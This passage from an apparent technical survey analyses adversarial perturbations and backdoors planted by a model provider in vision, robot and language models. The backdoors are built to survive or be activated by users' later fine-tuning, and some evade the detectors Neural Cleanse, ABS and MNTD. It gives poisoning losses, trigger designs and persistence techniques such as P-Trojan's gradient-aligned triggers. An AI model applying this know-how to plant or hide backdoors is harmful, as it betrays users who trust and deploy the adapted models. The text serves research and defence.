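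If this is right, an attacker should be able to compute a UAP with almost any realistic pictures. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this on networks trained on ImageNet. On ResNet-152, their targeted patterns sent 66.3% of test pictures to the chosen class when computed with ImageNet pictures, and 65.7%, 65.2% and 62.5% when computed with pictures from three unrelated collections. On Inception-v3, they reached 53.4% without ImageNet pictures, slightly above the 52% they cite for GAP, which used ImageNet pictures. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the pictures do have to look something like photographs. A pattern that the provider computes on product photographs should therefore also work on webcam pictures, provided the model still responds to it.

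Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain geometrically why one pattern works on many pictures. They computed the smallest change that alters each picture's label and found that these changes pointed in far fewer directions than chance would produce. A random pattern built from the 100 main directions changed 38% of labels, nearly four times as many as an ordinary random pattern of the same length. These shared directions can also explain transfer to an adapted model if adaptation mostly preserves them, but they did not test that.

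The explanations based on shared weights and on dominant features lead to different predictions:

- If shared weights are the main cause, a UAP should do much less to a network with a separate origin, and patterns aimed at the early layers should survive adaptation best.
- If dominant features are the main cause, a UAP should affect any network that has learned the same features, including a fresh one that has only copied the source model's outputs.

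Both explanations have some support. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' patterns also worked, though less well, on networks that shared no weights with the one used to compute them. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels and between 53.6% and 73.5% on five others. One computed on ResNet-152 changed 84.0% of that network's labels and about half as many, or slightly more, on the others. These results favour the features explanation, though shared weights may explain why the patterns worked better on the networks they were computed on.

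Targeted patterns transfer much less well between networks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues' "sea lion" pattern for VGG-16 made that network classify 82.9% of pictures as sea lions, compared with 13.7% on the closely related VGG-19 and 0.01% on ResNet-152. An adapted model is much more similar to its source model than these networks are to each other, so a targeted UAP may survive adaptation better than these figures suggest. Sheng and colleagues report only accuracy under UAPs, not which wrong labels the models gave, so their results do not show whether it does.

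The most direct test uses a student network that copies the source model. Sheng and colleagues found that copying alone removes little of a UAP's effect, as the features explanation predicts. The test is confounded, though, because the source model and the student both start from weights trained on ImageNet. The digit experiments suggest that a shared starting point matters, but much less than starting from the source model's own weights.

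### Perturbations designed to survive fine-tuning

Neither UAP nor GAP takes any account of what the user will do to the model later. Ban and Dong designed a *pre-trained adversarial perturbation* (PAP) for an attacker who has a public pre-trained model and knows nothing about the tasks for which others will fine-tune it. Since early layers change least, they attack the first layer directly. If f₁(x + v) is that layer's output for a perturbed picture, the attacker minimises

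L = −E_x ‖f₁(x + v)‖²

The perturbation makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible everywhere, which hides the useful signals in the picture. The loss uses no labels, classes or classifier, so it does not matter that the user will replace them.

They made two additions. One applies the same loss to the second layer as well. The other adds v to random noise images whose average brightness and contrast vary, so that the pattern doesn't depend too closely on the pre-training pictures. On ResNet-50, the noise raised the average error on new tasks from 71.2% to 77.8%. Noise matched to ImageNet's statistics did not help, giving an average error of 69.5%.

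Ban and Dong tested three pre-trained networks on ten tasks, including cars, pets, food and house numbers, after ordinary fine-tuning with labels. Each pixel could change by at most 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale, a slightly looser limit than Sheng and colleagues used. The table shows average error rates in per cent. Brightening every pixel by the full 0.05 gives a rough idea of the error without a real attack.

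| Pre-trained network | Brightening only | 2017 UAP | Best earlier method | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 13.0 | 43.9 | 59.3 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.8 | 55.2 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| Vision transformer | 12.5 | 55.2 | 77.7 | 95.3 |

On ImageNet, the pre-training data, the 2017 UAP produced an error rate of 88.1% with ResNet-101, compared with only 37.4% for the basic PAP. After fine-tuning on new tasks, the order reversed, with 43.9% for the UAP and 67.0% for the basic PAP. An attacker who optimises for the source model may therefore do much less damage than they could to models fine-tuned from it. Sheng and colleagues tested only UAP and GAP, both of which optimise for the source model, so their figures may understate what a provider could do.

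As the shared-weights explanation predicts, attacking lower layers worked better on new tasks. When Ban and Dong added a heavily weighted loss on the later layers of ResNet-50, the average error fell from 72.6% to 62.4%.

Their explanation is *gradient alignment*, the average cosine similarity between the steps that the algorithm takes for different pictures. On ResNet-101, it was 0.61 for the basic PAP and 0.002 for the UAP. If the steps are nearly the same for every picture, they are probably similar for pictures from a new dataset too. This explanation fits the results for the two ResNets but not for the vision transformer, where the basic PAP had an alignment of only 0.14 and still caused an error rate of 94.0%. A rival method with almost the same alignment, 0.13, caused an error rate of 53.4%.

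On ResNet-101, the full PAP caused error rates of only 11.4% on house numbers and 14.6% on CIFAR-10, but 90% or more on five of the other tasks. More fine-tuning did not reliably weaken the attack. On STL10, a ten-class set of everyday objects and animals, accuracy under the PAP was 55.0% after five epochs and 29.0% after nineteen, while clean accuracy rose from 95.4% to 97.0%. If the attack's effect after fine-tuning depended only on how far the weights had moved, accuracy under the PAP should have risen. Adversarial fine-tuning, a defence covered later, removed most of the PAP's effect and nearly all of its advantage over the UAP.

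### Universal attacks on foundation models

Many users now adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to their own task, and recent attacks target these models. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) still treat the PAP and a later method, AdvEncoder, as effective attacks on models that users have tuned on their own data. They cite an earlier defence study in which accuracy without the defence fell from 82.0% on clean pictures to 35.6% under attack.

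Other work suggests that the attacker may not need the victim's source model. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), a pattern computed on one model for analysing tissue images substantially reduced the performance of that model and of six others whose weights the attack never used. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes UAPs on a changing selection of CLIP models and reports transfer across datasets, domains, models and tasks.

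*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) makes the universal pattern targeted. The attacker describes the target class in words and optimises the pattern with one CLIP model and a public dataset. The pattern then makes a range of other models give the chosen answer for many pictures. Zhang, Benz and colleagues had found almost no targeted transfer between unrelated networks, so either CLIP's features are more widely shared or the newer method is better at finding shared features. Either way, keeping a source model private would not be enough to protect models adapted from it against UAPs.

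Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, argue that pictures vary too much for one faint pattern to force a chosen answer on all of them. They instead train a generator that makes a separate perturbation for each picture. The attacker picks a "threat image" from the desired class, and the generator is trained to make any picture's features match those of that image. They tested the attack on ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-10 pictures as the attacker's data. It produced the chosen label for 93.4% of pictures on average when the user's task was STL10, and for 60.8% on a set of animal pictures.

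Once trained, such a generator needs only one pass per picture, which removes much of the speed advantage of universal patterns. However, it still has to receive each picture before the victim's model does.

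## Backdoors planted during source training

To plant a backdoor, a provider usually poisons the source set. The provider picks a target class c and a function B that adds the trigger to a picture. It then replaces a share ρ of the labelled pairs (x, y) with pairs (B(x), c) and trains as normal. In effect, training minimises

L = (1 − ρ) E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + ρ E[ℓ(f(B(x)), c)]

where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. With ρ = 0.2 and "backpack" as the target class, about 563 of the 2,817 Amazon pictures would carry the trigger and the label "backpack", whatever they really show. Mugs and staplers have little in common except the trigger, so the easiest way for the network to fit these labels is to learn the trigger. The remaining pictures keep the model accurate on clean inputs.

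In much of the research on backdoors, attackers keep ρ small and the labels believable so that someone who inspects the training data notices nothing. In source-free adaptation, only the provider sees the source data, so it can poison a fifth of them or more as long as the model stays accurate on clean images.

### Four standard triggers

**BadNets** replaces a fixed patch of the image with a pattern. Ahmed and colleagues used an 8×8-pixel patch, about 0.13% of a 224×224 image. Networks learn such a patch easily. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% on handwritten digits with 10% of the training images poisoned.

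**Blended** mixes a second image, k, into the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, define it as

B(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

Ahmed and colleagues set α to 0.3 and used a Hello Kitty cartoon as k. Where the original image has a pixel value of 200 and the cartoon has 50, the blended value is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155. The pixel changes by 45 steps, compared with a limit of 10 for the UAPs. Blending also reduces the original image's contrast by 30% everywhere. An attacker can use a small α in training and a larger one at test time, and Chen and colleagues found that ASR rises with α.

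**SIG** adds a wave of brightness. For a picture with m columns, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, add the same value to every pixel in column j:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues use Δ = 20 and f = 6, which adds six faint vertical bands to the picture, each at most 20 steps brighter or darker than before. They add the wave only to training images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the network can already recognise those images without the wave. In their tests on handwritten digits, with a similar signal at the same strength in training and testing, poisoning 20% of the target class gave an ASR between 23% and 77%, depending on the digit.

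Sheng and colleagues use the same wave but poison images from all classes and relabel them. Their version of SIG is therefore easier to detect in the training data than the original, and probably easier for a network to learn. The change suits their threat model because a provider who controls the labels has no reason to leave them correct.

**WaNet** adds nothing to the picture and bends it slightly instead. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, build the distortion, called a warping field, in four steps:

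1. Lay a grid of k by k control points over the picture and give each a random horizontal and vertical shift.
2. Rescale the shifts so that their average size is s.
3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Clip any shift that would reach outside the picture.

The attacker creates this field once and applies it to every image. Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5 and found the distortion almost invisible only for k below 6 and s below 0.75. In their test, people asked to tell backdoored images from clean ones misjudged 28.0% of the images with WaNet, 7.4% with patches, 5.7% with Blended and 2.6% with SIG.

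They also noticed that a network trained this way tends to learn pixel-level traces of the processing instead of the warp itself. To prevent this, they distort another 20% of the training images with randomly altered warps and leave those labels correct, so the network has to learn one particular warp.

Ordinary poisoning with these triggers includes no step to make the backdoor outlast later training by the user. Some newer attacks add one.

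### How much survives adaptation

In 2017, Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor could survive retraining for a new task. They retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on labelled images of Swedish ones, and its accuracy was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present. The two 2023 papers studied adaptation without labels for the target data.

In Ahmed and colleagues' main example, the backdoors remained almost fully effective after adaptation with SHOT from OfficeHome's real-world photographs to art. The attack success rate was 100% for all three backdoors on the source photographs. After adaptation, it was 99.6% for BadNets, 98.1% for Blended and 99.9% for WaNet.

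Results for other domain pairs vary much more. The table lists the ASR that Ahmed and colleagues reported after SHOT, in per cent, averaged over the available source domains for each target.

| Benchmark | Target domain | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Art | 96.7 | 89.1 | 99.6 |
| OfficeHome | Clip art | 88.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| OfficeHome | Product | 90.8 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
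| OfficeHome | Real world | 82.1 | 39.9 | 86.2 |
| Office | Amazon | 53.6 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Office | Webcam | 99.4 | 86.5 | 99.8 |
| Office | Digital SLR | 98.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| VisDA-C | Real photographs | 95.8 | not reported | 31.8 |

The lowest single figure is 27.0%, for Blended from clip art to real-world photographs. The clip-art model's Blended backdoor reached 90.0% when the target was product pictures, so much of the difference must come from the target domain. Real-world photographs often have busy backgrounds that might hide a faint cartoon, though many art pictures are just as busy and Blended averages 89.1% on them.

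On Office, all three backdoors are weakest when the target is Amazon. A weak backdoor in the source model does not seem to be the reason, because the SLR model's WaNet backdoor scored 99.6% after adaptation to webcam pictures and only 42.6% after adaptation to Amazon pictures. Two other explanations are plausible, but the Office results are not enough to tell which is right. The Amazon set is 3.5 times as large as the webcam set, so the same number of epochs means about 3.5 times as many weight updates. Amazon pictures also differ more from SLR pictures than webcam pictures do, so each update may change the model more.

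It is also unclear how much of any drop in ASR is due to adaptation. A trigger learned on clip art may work less well on photographs even before the user trains anything. Checking this requires testing the unadapted source model on triggered target pictures, but Ahmed and colleagues report its ASR only on source pictures. Sheng and colleagues observed that ASR falls quickly early in adaptation, which suggests that training accounts for some of the drop.

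Most of these tests used ResNet-50, which may make BadNets look weaker than it is. From art to clip art, ASR was 74.2% with ResNet-50 but between 95.1% and 99.8% with four other networks. Two other triggers survived. ISSBA, which hides a different pattern in each picture, reached an ASR of 93.3% from art to clip art and 96.8% in the other direction. BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours, reached 43.9% and 99.9% respectively.

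A backdoor in the source model is hard to detect from the adapted model's accuracy on clean pictures. In adaptation from art to clip art, a model adapted from a source without a backdoor classified 56.7% of clean pictures correctly, and one adapted from a source with a BadNets backdoor classified 55.6%. From clip art to art, the figures were 68.0% and 67.4%.

### Why the two papers report different numbers

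Sheng and colleagues found weaker backdoors than Ahmed and colleagues after adaptation with SHOT on OfficeHome. Sheng and colleagues reported attack success rates of 80.2% for BadNets and 48.3% for WaNet, while Ahmed and colleagues' results average 89.5% for BadNets and 94.1% for WaNet over the benchmark's twelve tasks.

Choosing different domain pairs can produce gaps of this size, and quoting only the real-world-to-art result overstates the threat. The choice of pairs probably doesn't explain the gap for WaNet, though, because even its lowest result on OfficeHome in Ahmed and colleagues' tests was 82.9%.

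Differences in poisoning rate may help explain why some backdoors survive adaptation better than others. Sheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the source pictures, while Ahmed and colleagues poisoned 20% on Office and OfficeHome and 40% on VisDA-C. A higher rate normally makes a backdoor stronger in the source model, but it does not necessarily make the backdoor last longer. In Min and colleagues' experiments with labelled fine-tuning, backdoors were easier to remove at a 10% rate than at 1%. On VisDA-C, WaNet reached only 31.8% even at a 40% rate.

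For WaNet, the trigger settings are a better explanation. Ahmed and colleagues set k to 224 and s to 1. On a picture 224 pixels wide, that gives each pixel its own control point and random shift, so step 3 has nothing left to smooth. The result is jittered pixels instead of a gently bent picture, which should look more like grain and is probably easier for a network to detect. These settings are also far outside the range that Nguyen and Tran found almost invisible. Sheng and colleagues do not give their settings for the warp, the patch, α or Δ. If they kept Nguyen and Tran's values, the two groups tested very different attacks, both called WaNet.

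A provider can choose a high poisoning rate because the user never sees the source data. The provider is more constrained in using a coarse trigger, because the trigger has to appear in the pictures that the deployed model receives, where a person might notice it.

### Whether SHOT or NRC resists better

The two papers also seem to disagree about methods. Sheng and colleagues find SHOT more resistant than NRC, because SHOT models classify more triggered pictures correctly. They report one exception, Blended on DomainNet126, where attacked accuracy is 38.7% for SHOT and 40.9% for NRC. Ahmed and colleagues compared four source-free methods against BadNets on two OfficeHome tasks, and there NRC has a lower ASR than SHOT:

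| Method | Art→Clip art: clean accuracy | Art→Clip art: ASR | Clip art→Art: clean accuracy | Clip art→Art: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 55.6 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 96.3 |
| G-SFDA | 55.0 | 97.2 | 64.1 | 99.6 |
| NRC | 56.9 | 60.7 | 67.9 | 83.9 |
| AaD | 58.4 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 67.7 |

NRC's lower ASR than SHOT's is consistent with the methods' designs. SHOT freezes the provider's classifier, which links the trigger's features to the target class, while NRC retrains it. But one trigger and two tasks are weak evidence for ranking the methods. AaD has a higher ASR than SHOT on one task and a much lower ASR on the other.

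The results need not conflict at all, because the papers measured different things. A triggered picture counts as correct only if the model either keeps it out of the target class or is right to put it there. If t is the share of test pictures that really belong to the target class, then

attacked accuracy ≤ 1 − ASR + t

With 65 classes of equal size, t is about 1.5%. In Sheng and colleagues' art-to-clip-art results, SHOT's attacked accuracy could therefore be anything up to 27%, and NRC's anything up to 41%. NRC could have both a lower ASR and a lower attacked accuracy than SHOT if retraining the classifier moved many triggered pictures from "backpack" to another wrong class.

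That is a guess, but reporting both measures for the same models would easily test it. For now, which method looks safer depends on the measure. None of the four methods in Ahmed and colleagues' comparison is a defence, since the lowest ASR for any of them was 60.7%.

### What the measures leave out

The inequality also shows how much a low ASR can understate a backdoor's damage. After SHOT on OfficeHome, Sheng and colleagues' WaNet backdoor hits its target only 48.3% of the time. That still limits accuracy on attacked images to about 53%, and the true figure may be well below that. A SHOT model without the backdoor classifies about 72% of clean images correctly.

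Attacked accuracy has the opposite fault, because it counts every mistake on a triggered image as an effect of the backdoor. Blended and SIG alter the whole image, and an overlay that removes 30% of the contrast would cause some mistakes even in a model without a backdoor. A patch covering 0.13% of the image should cause very few such mistakes.

The remedy is a control. The experimenter trains an honest source model, adapts it in the same way and tests it on the same triggered pictures. Only the difference between its accuracy and the backdoored model's belongs to the backdoor. Gu and colleagues built this comparison into their original definition. For a triggered input x, the attack on a user who retrains the model succeeds if

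f_adv(x) ≠ f_honest(x)

where both models have gone through the same retraining.

Neither 2023 paper includes this control, which tests a model without a backdoor on images with the trigger. Ahmed and colleagues trained and adapted such models but tested them only on clean images. The control matters more for Sheng and colleagues' results, which rely on accuracy under attack.

Their defence trains a fresh network to copy the backdoored one and removes most of the backdoor, so the new network is a rough substitute for one that was never backdoored. With Blended, it classifies 68.1% of clean pictures and 51.7% of triggered ones correctly, a loss of 16.4 points. With BadNets, the figures are 67.4% and 66.1%, a loss of 1.3 points. This pattern would be expected if the overlay itself causes much of the remaining damage. However, some of the backdoor may have survived the copying, which would make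 the overlay look more harmful than it is. On the other hand, the defence also trains the network to withstand small changes, so a model that was never backdoored and lacked that training might lose more.

Even so, the overlay cannot explain most of the drop in the firm's case. Blended cuts accuracy there from 90.8% to 4.1%, while the overlay alone might lower it by 16 points, or even twice that. The backdoor's share is much less certain on DomainNet126. SHOT models without a backdoor score 66.8% on clean pictures there. If the backdoored ones are about as accurate, Blended lowers their accuracy by 28 points, and the overlay alone could cause more than half of that drop. The one exception to Sheng and colleagues' ranking also becomes doubtful. NRC models are more accurate than SHOT models on clean DomainNet126 pictures, at 69.6%, so under the same assumption Blended lowers accuracy by about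 29 points for NRC and 28 for SHOT.

WaNet probably needs less correction, at least in its original form. Nguyen and Tran's backdoored CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.6% of images with random warps that were not the trigger, compared with 94.2% of clean images. However, the model had been trained to handle such warps, and the warps were gentle, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of Ahmed and colleagues' pixel jitter.

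A control matters much less for ASR, because a damaged image is not especially likely to be classified as the attacker's target class. The 98% ASR that Ahmed and colleagues report for Blended is clearly due to the backdoor. At 27%, a control would be useful, because the model may assign many damaged images to the same few classes by chance.

### A test on brain signals

*Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing baseline, but it studies brain–computer interfaces rather than image recognition. These interfaces turn electrical signals from the scalp into commands. The signals differ from person to person, so each person is in effect a separate domain. The attacker adds a short repeating pulse to some recordings, changes their labels, and publishes them with unaltered recordings from several people. A new user downloads the recordings, aligns their statistics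 with those of the user's own unlabelled signals, and trains a model on them.

Jiang and colleagues tested three networks on four two-class datasets. They calculated ASR only on signals from the non-target class that the model classified correctly without the pulse, so ordinary errors and true members of the target class could not inflate it. The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets.

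| Network | ASR, honest data | ASR, 5% poisoned at random | ASR, after fine-tuning on labelled user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1.8 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| DeepCNN | 0.7 | 68.1 | 18.1 |
| ShallowCNN | 5.0 | 27.0 | 4.7 |

The pulse hardly affects the clean models, so almost all of the effect in the middle column comes from the poisoning. Balanced accuracy on clean signals barely changed, from 66.7% to 67.1% for EEGNet. When the attacker favored varied recordings that a clean model classified confidently, ASR rose to about 92% for EEGNet and 62% for ShallowCNN at the same 5% poisoning rate.

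The user holds the poisoned data and trains on them directly, so this is not source-free adaptation. The middle column shows that a trigger learned on some people's signals works on another person's, which the attacks on SHOT and NRC require. It does not show that a planted backdoor survives later training.

The last column, where the user fine-tunes the whole network on labels for 20% of the new person's signals, comes closer. The backdoor loses between two-fifths and four-fifths of its ASR there, but the losses vary widely between datasets. EEGNet's ASR fell from 83.2% to 11.0% on the dataset with by far the weakest pulse, which was 0.2% of the signal's usual variation. It fell from 78.1% to 61.4% on the dataset with the strongest pulse, which was as large as that variation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning masks a faint pulse more easily. The two datasets in between do not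 follow this order exactly, but trigger strength would also help explain why Ahmed and colleagues' coarse version of WaNet survived so much better than Sheng and colleagues' version.

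## Backdoors designed to survive or await adaptation

Researchers have also built backdoors that persist through the user's later training. Others are designed to stay inactive in the delivered model and start working only once the user has adapted it.

### Making the backdoor last

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of hand-made triggers. A white square, for example, never appears in the user's pictures, so the user's training does nothing to maintain the network's response to it. The paper's attack, TransTroj, uses a trigger that already resembles the target class in the network's feature space, so training on the user's pictures of that class should help keep the backdoor working.

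The attacker starts with a clean model, downloads ten pictures of the target class, such as dogs, and averages their features into a reference r. The attacker then searches for a trigger, a pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 10 and brings the features of arbitrary pictures as close as possible to r. Finally, the attacker retrains the network to bring the features of pictures with the trigger even closer to r while keeping the features of clean pictures unchanged.

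The pattern is effectively a targeted UAP with the same size limit that Sheng and colleagues used. Like the perturbation in the linear example, it acts on features needed to classify clean pictures.

Wang and colleagues used an attack called TransTroj on three image networks, then fine-tuned all the networks' layers on six labelled datasets. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was between 91.5% and 100%. BadEncoder, an earlier attack that uses a fixed patch, stayed below 10% in 13 of the 18 cases. ASR depended heavily on the trigger's design. Replacing TransTroj's trigger with a patch, with everything else the same, reduced ASR on three of the tasks from about 99% or more to 69%, 11% and 6%.

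It is less clear how much the retraining adds, because they report no test of the optimised trigger on an untampered model after the same fine-tuning. If the trigger also worked on that model, part of the backdoor's effect would come from a universal adversarial perturbation, which requires no tampering.

Pruning neurons that are barely active on clean inputs removed Liu and colleagues' face-recognition backdoor, but it works poorly against TransTroj. Disabling half of the channels left the attack success rate at 89.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.3% to 76.7%. This would be expected if the backdoor uses channels that are also used to classify clean images.

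An attacker can also put the backdoor in the parts of a model that the user's training changes little. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers fine-tuned clean models and compared each part of the network before and after. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than parts such as the one that outputs the movements. Their attack, INFUSE, trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes the rest. The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a blue mug on the table.

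After fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, INFUSE had an average ASR of 95.3% on one set of simulated tasks and 79.8% on a real robot arm. The corresponding figures for BadVLA, an earlier attack, were 31.7% and 36.6%. The best evidence for the principle comes from varying only the location of the backdoor. On the simulated tasks, ASR was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts of the model, 42.2% with it spread over the whole model, and 10.8% with it in the parts that change most.

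Attack success rate (ASR) has a weaker meaning here than in image classification, because it measures how much more often the robot fails at its task when the trigger is present, whether or not it makes the movement the attacker wanted. The real arm knocked over the right object in 44% of trials without the mug in view and in 8% with it.

Zhou and colleagues also chose the stable parts partly by fine-tuning on the same groups of simulated tasks that they later used for testing. A real attacker would have to use other tasks, but would probably choose the same parts because the differences between them are 100 times or more. *ATAAT* (2026), another attack on robot models, applies the idea to smaller groups of weights. It puts the backdoor in weights that stay dormant on clean data and therefore receive very small updates, like the second weight in the linear example.

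Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, instead look for a trigger that the user's own training reinforces. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the clean task and g_b the gradient of the backdoor's loss. A small training step of size η on the clean task changes the backdoor's loss by about −η g_b · g_c. If the two gradients point in similar directions, this change is negative and the step strengthens the backdoor. P-Trojan, their attack on language models, therefore chooses trigger words that maximise the cosine similarity

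cos(g_b, g_c) = (g_b · g_c) / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖)

In one comparison, the gradient similarity was 0.20 for a fixed trigger of rare words and 0.60 for an optimised trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data lowered the fixed trigger's ASR from 100% to 70%, while the optimised trigger's stayed at 100%. The gradient argument cannot fully explain this, because 0.20 is also positive, so fine-tuning should have strengthened the fixed trigger's backdoor too. One possible reason is that P-Trojan's objective compares gradients at the model's last layer rather than over all the weights.

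The main tests used three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker tied the backdoor to a sentiment-classification task and trained the model to refuse to answer when the trigger appeared. The user then fine-tuned the model on clean examples of that task, and afterward on mathematics and programming. P-Trojan kept 99% to 100% of its original attack success rate, while the fixed trigger kept 0% to 10%.

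This result depends on the user mixing clean sentiment examples into the second round of training. When Cui and colleagues left those examples out for one model, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. The backdoor seems to last as long as the user keeps training the model on the task the attacker tied it to.

### Making adaptation the switch

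To create a backdoor that the user's training activates, the attacker has to predict what that training will do. The usual tool is *two-level optimisation*, in which one optimisation problem contains another. In general form, the attacker solves

min_θ  L_attack(A(θ)) + λ L_hide(θ)

Here θ is the weights the provider delivers, and A(θ) is the weights after the user's training. The inner level is the user's training, which the attacker imitates on substitute data. At the outer level, the attacker searches for a good starting point θ. The first term is small if the trigger works after training, and the second is small if the delivered model looks normal. The number λ sets the balance between them.

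In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a few training steps, test the resulting model on pictures containing the trigger, and backpropagate the error through those steps to adjust the model's parameters θ and the trigger. They also require the model's outputs on clean pictures to stay close to a clean model's before the simulated training, and its accuracy on clean pictures to be good afterward. Earlier attacks of this kind, which they trace back to 2019, needed the user's data or a close substitute, while Dormant Backdoor can use a public dataset.

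In the hardest test, the attacker had only ImageNet data, and the user then fine-tuned CLIP on a different dataset with 16 labelled images per class. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

| User's dataset | BadNets | Blended | Dormant Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2 → 4.5 | 100.0 → 28.7 | 0.1 → 99.2 |
| Flowers102 | 99.5 → 20.6 | 99.9 → 32.9 | 0.1 → 99.2 |
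| Food101 | 99.8 → 40.2 | 98.8 → 44.8 | 0.6 → 99.6 |
| OxfordPets | 99.4 → 57.0 | 99.0 → 86.2 | 0.1 → 99.6 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9 → 63.6 | 99.2 → 64.6 | 0.2 → 99.7 |

The trigger is again a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 10, so it might work partly as a UAP. The low figures before fine-tuning are evidence against this, because the delivered model behaves much like a clean one and the pattern has almost no effect on it.

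Li and colleagues also ran tests in which the attacker had half of a dataset's classes and the user had the other half. ASR stayed above 94% when they varied the user's training method, optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs. When they removed the attack's imitation of the user's training, ASR was 85.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after it, compared with 0.3% and 99.5% for the full attack. The imitation therefore does more to hide the backdoor before fine-tuning than to help it survive.

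It is unclear why the trigger rarely works before fine-tuning. The published loss compares the delivered model with a clean one only on clean pictures, so no term directly penalises a trigger that already works, yet removing this comparison raised ASR before fine-tuning from 0.3% to 99.2%. The paper also does not explain how an attacker with only ImageNet would know the target class, which was the first class of each user's dataset.

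Dormant Backdoor evaded all seven defences that Li and colleagues tried, whereas BadNets and Blended evaded none. The researchers attribute this to the defences looking for a backdoor that is already active. If they are right, a user should test the model again after adapting it.

Unlearning, like fine-tuning, can activate a backdoor. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker adds camouflage examples that suppress the backdoor. The backdoor becomes active when the victim makes the model unlearn those examples.

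### BadBone and the detectors

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on users who adapt a model without changing its weights. In *visual prompt learning*, the user freezes the model and trains a prompt, which is a patch or border of pixels added to every picture. A fixed scheme matches some of the model's original classes to the user's classes. The backdoor needs both a learned prompt and a trigger, here a small white square.

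BadBone approximates two-level optimisation by alternating between two steps. The attacker learns a prompt as the user would, then holds it fixed and trains the model to respond to the prompt and trigger together. The attacker also trains the model on clean images, with and without the prompt, to keep it accurate.

With ResNet-50, the attack success rate was between 96.9% and 99.2% on three datasets. The same trigger achieved 10.7% to 23.0% on an untampered model with a prompt, so the backdoor accounts for most of the effect. Without a prompt, the trigger sent only 0.10% of ImageNet images to the target class, which is the normal share for one of 1,000 equally sized classes.

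The attacker needs to know a good deal about the user's task. In the main tests, the attacker and the user each had half of the same labelled training set. When a similar collection of everyday pictures replaced the attacker's half, the ASR was still 97.6%. With a collection of faces, the ASR was 79.3%, but the model's clean accuracy on the user's ten-class task was only 11.5%, barely better than guessing, so any user with labels would reject it.

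Yang, Wen and colleagues ran three detectors on six BadBone models, one targeted and one untargeted for each of three networks. The untargeted version is meant to produce any wrong answer. Neural Cleanse and ABS try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, while MNTD trains 50 classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

| Network | Version | Neural Cleanse score (above 2 is suspicious) | ABS | MNTD classifiers that flagged it |
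|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Targeted | 1.13 | clean | 2% |
| ResNet-18 | Untargeted | 1.28 | clean | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | Targeted | 1.37 | clean | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 1.37 | clean | 40% |
| BiT | Targeted | 1.03 | clean | 98% |
| BiT | Untargeted | 1.45 | clean | 100% |

Neural Cleanse and ABS missed every model, and MNTD clearly caught only the two based on BiT, a ResNet-50 variant trained on more data. Yang, Wen and colleagues ran the detectors on models with the prompt already attached, where the white square alone activated the backdoor. Their suggestion that the detectors fail because the backdoor is dormant without a prompt therefore does not explain these misses. The misses also weaken the advice to test again after adaptation, since detectors can miss an active backdoor too.

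Their verdict on CLP, a method for removing backdoors, seems too harsh. CLP worked on ResNet-18, but they call it ineffective because accuracy on the user's task fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. An untampered ResNet-18 with a prompt scores only 54.1% on that task. The attacked model was more accurate because the attacker had trained it on pictures like the user's, and most of the drop came from losing that advantage.

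### Side effects on unrelated tasks

A backdoor can also become noticeable when someone uses the model for a task that the attacker did not plan for. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four language models and then trained new classifiers on top of them for unrelated tasks, using labelled data and usually keeping the rest of the model frozen. They taught one model to treat any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative, then trained it to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. It put 6.1% of the test entries under "Animal" without the trigger word and 99.9% with it.

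The likely reason is that triggered texts form their own cluster in the model's feature space, so a new classifier tends to give them all the same label. That label is hard to predict. A backdoor aimed at "Sports" in a news task led to "Athlete" in the encyclopedia task, but one aimed at "Sci/Tech" led to "Animal".

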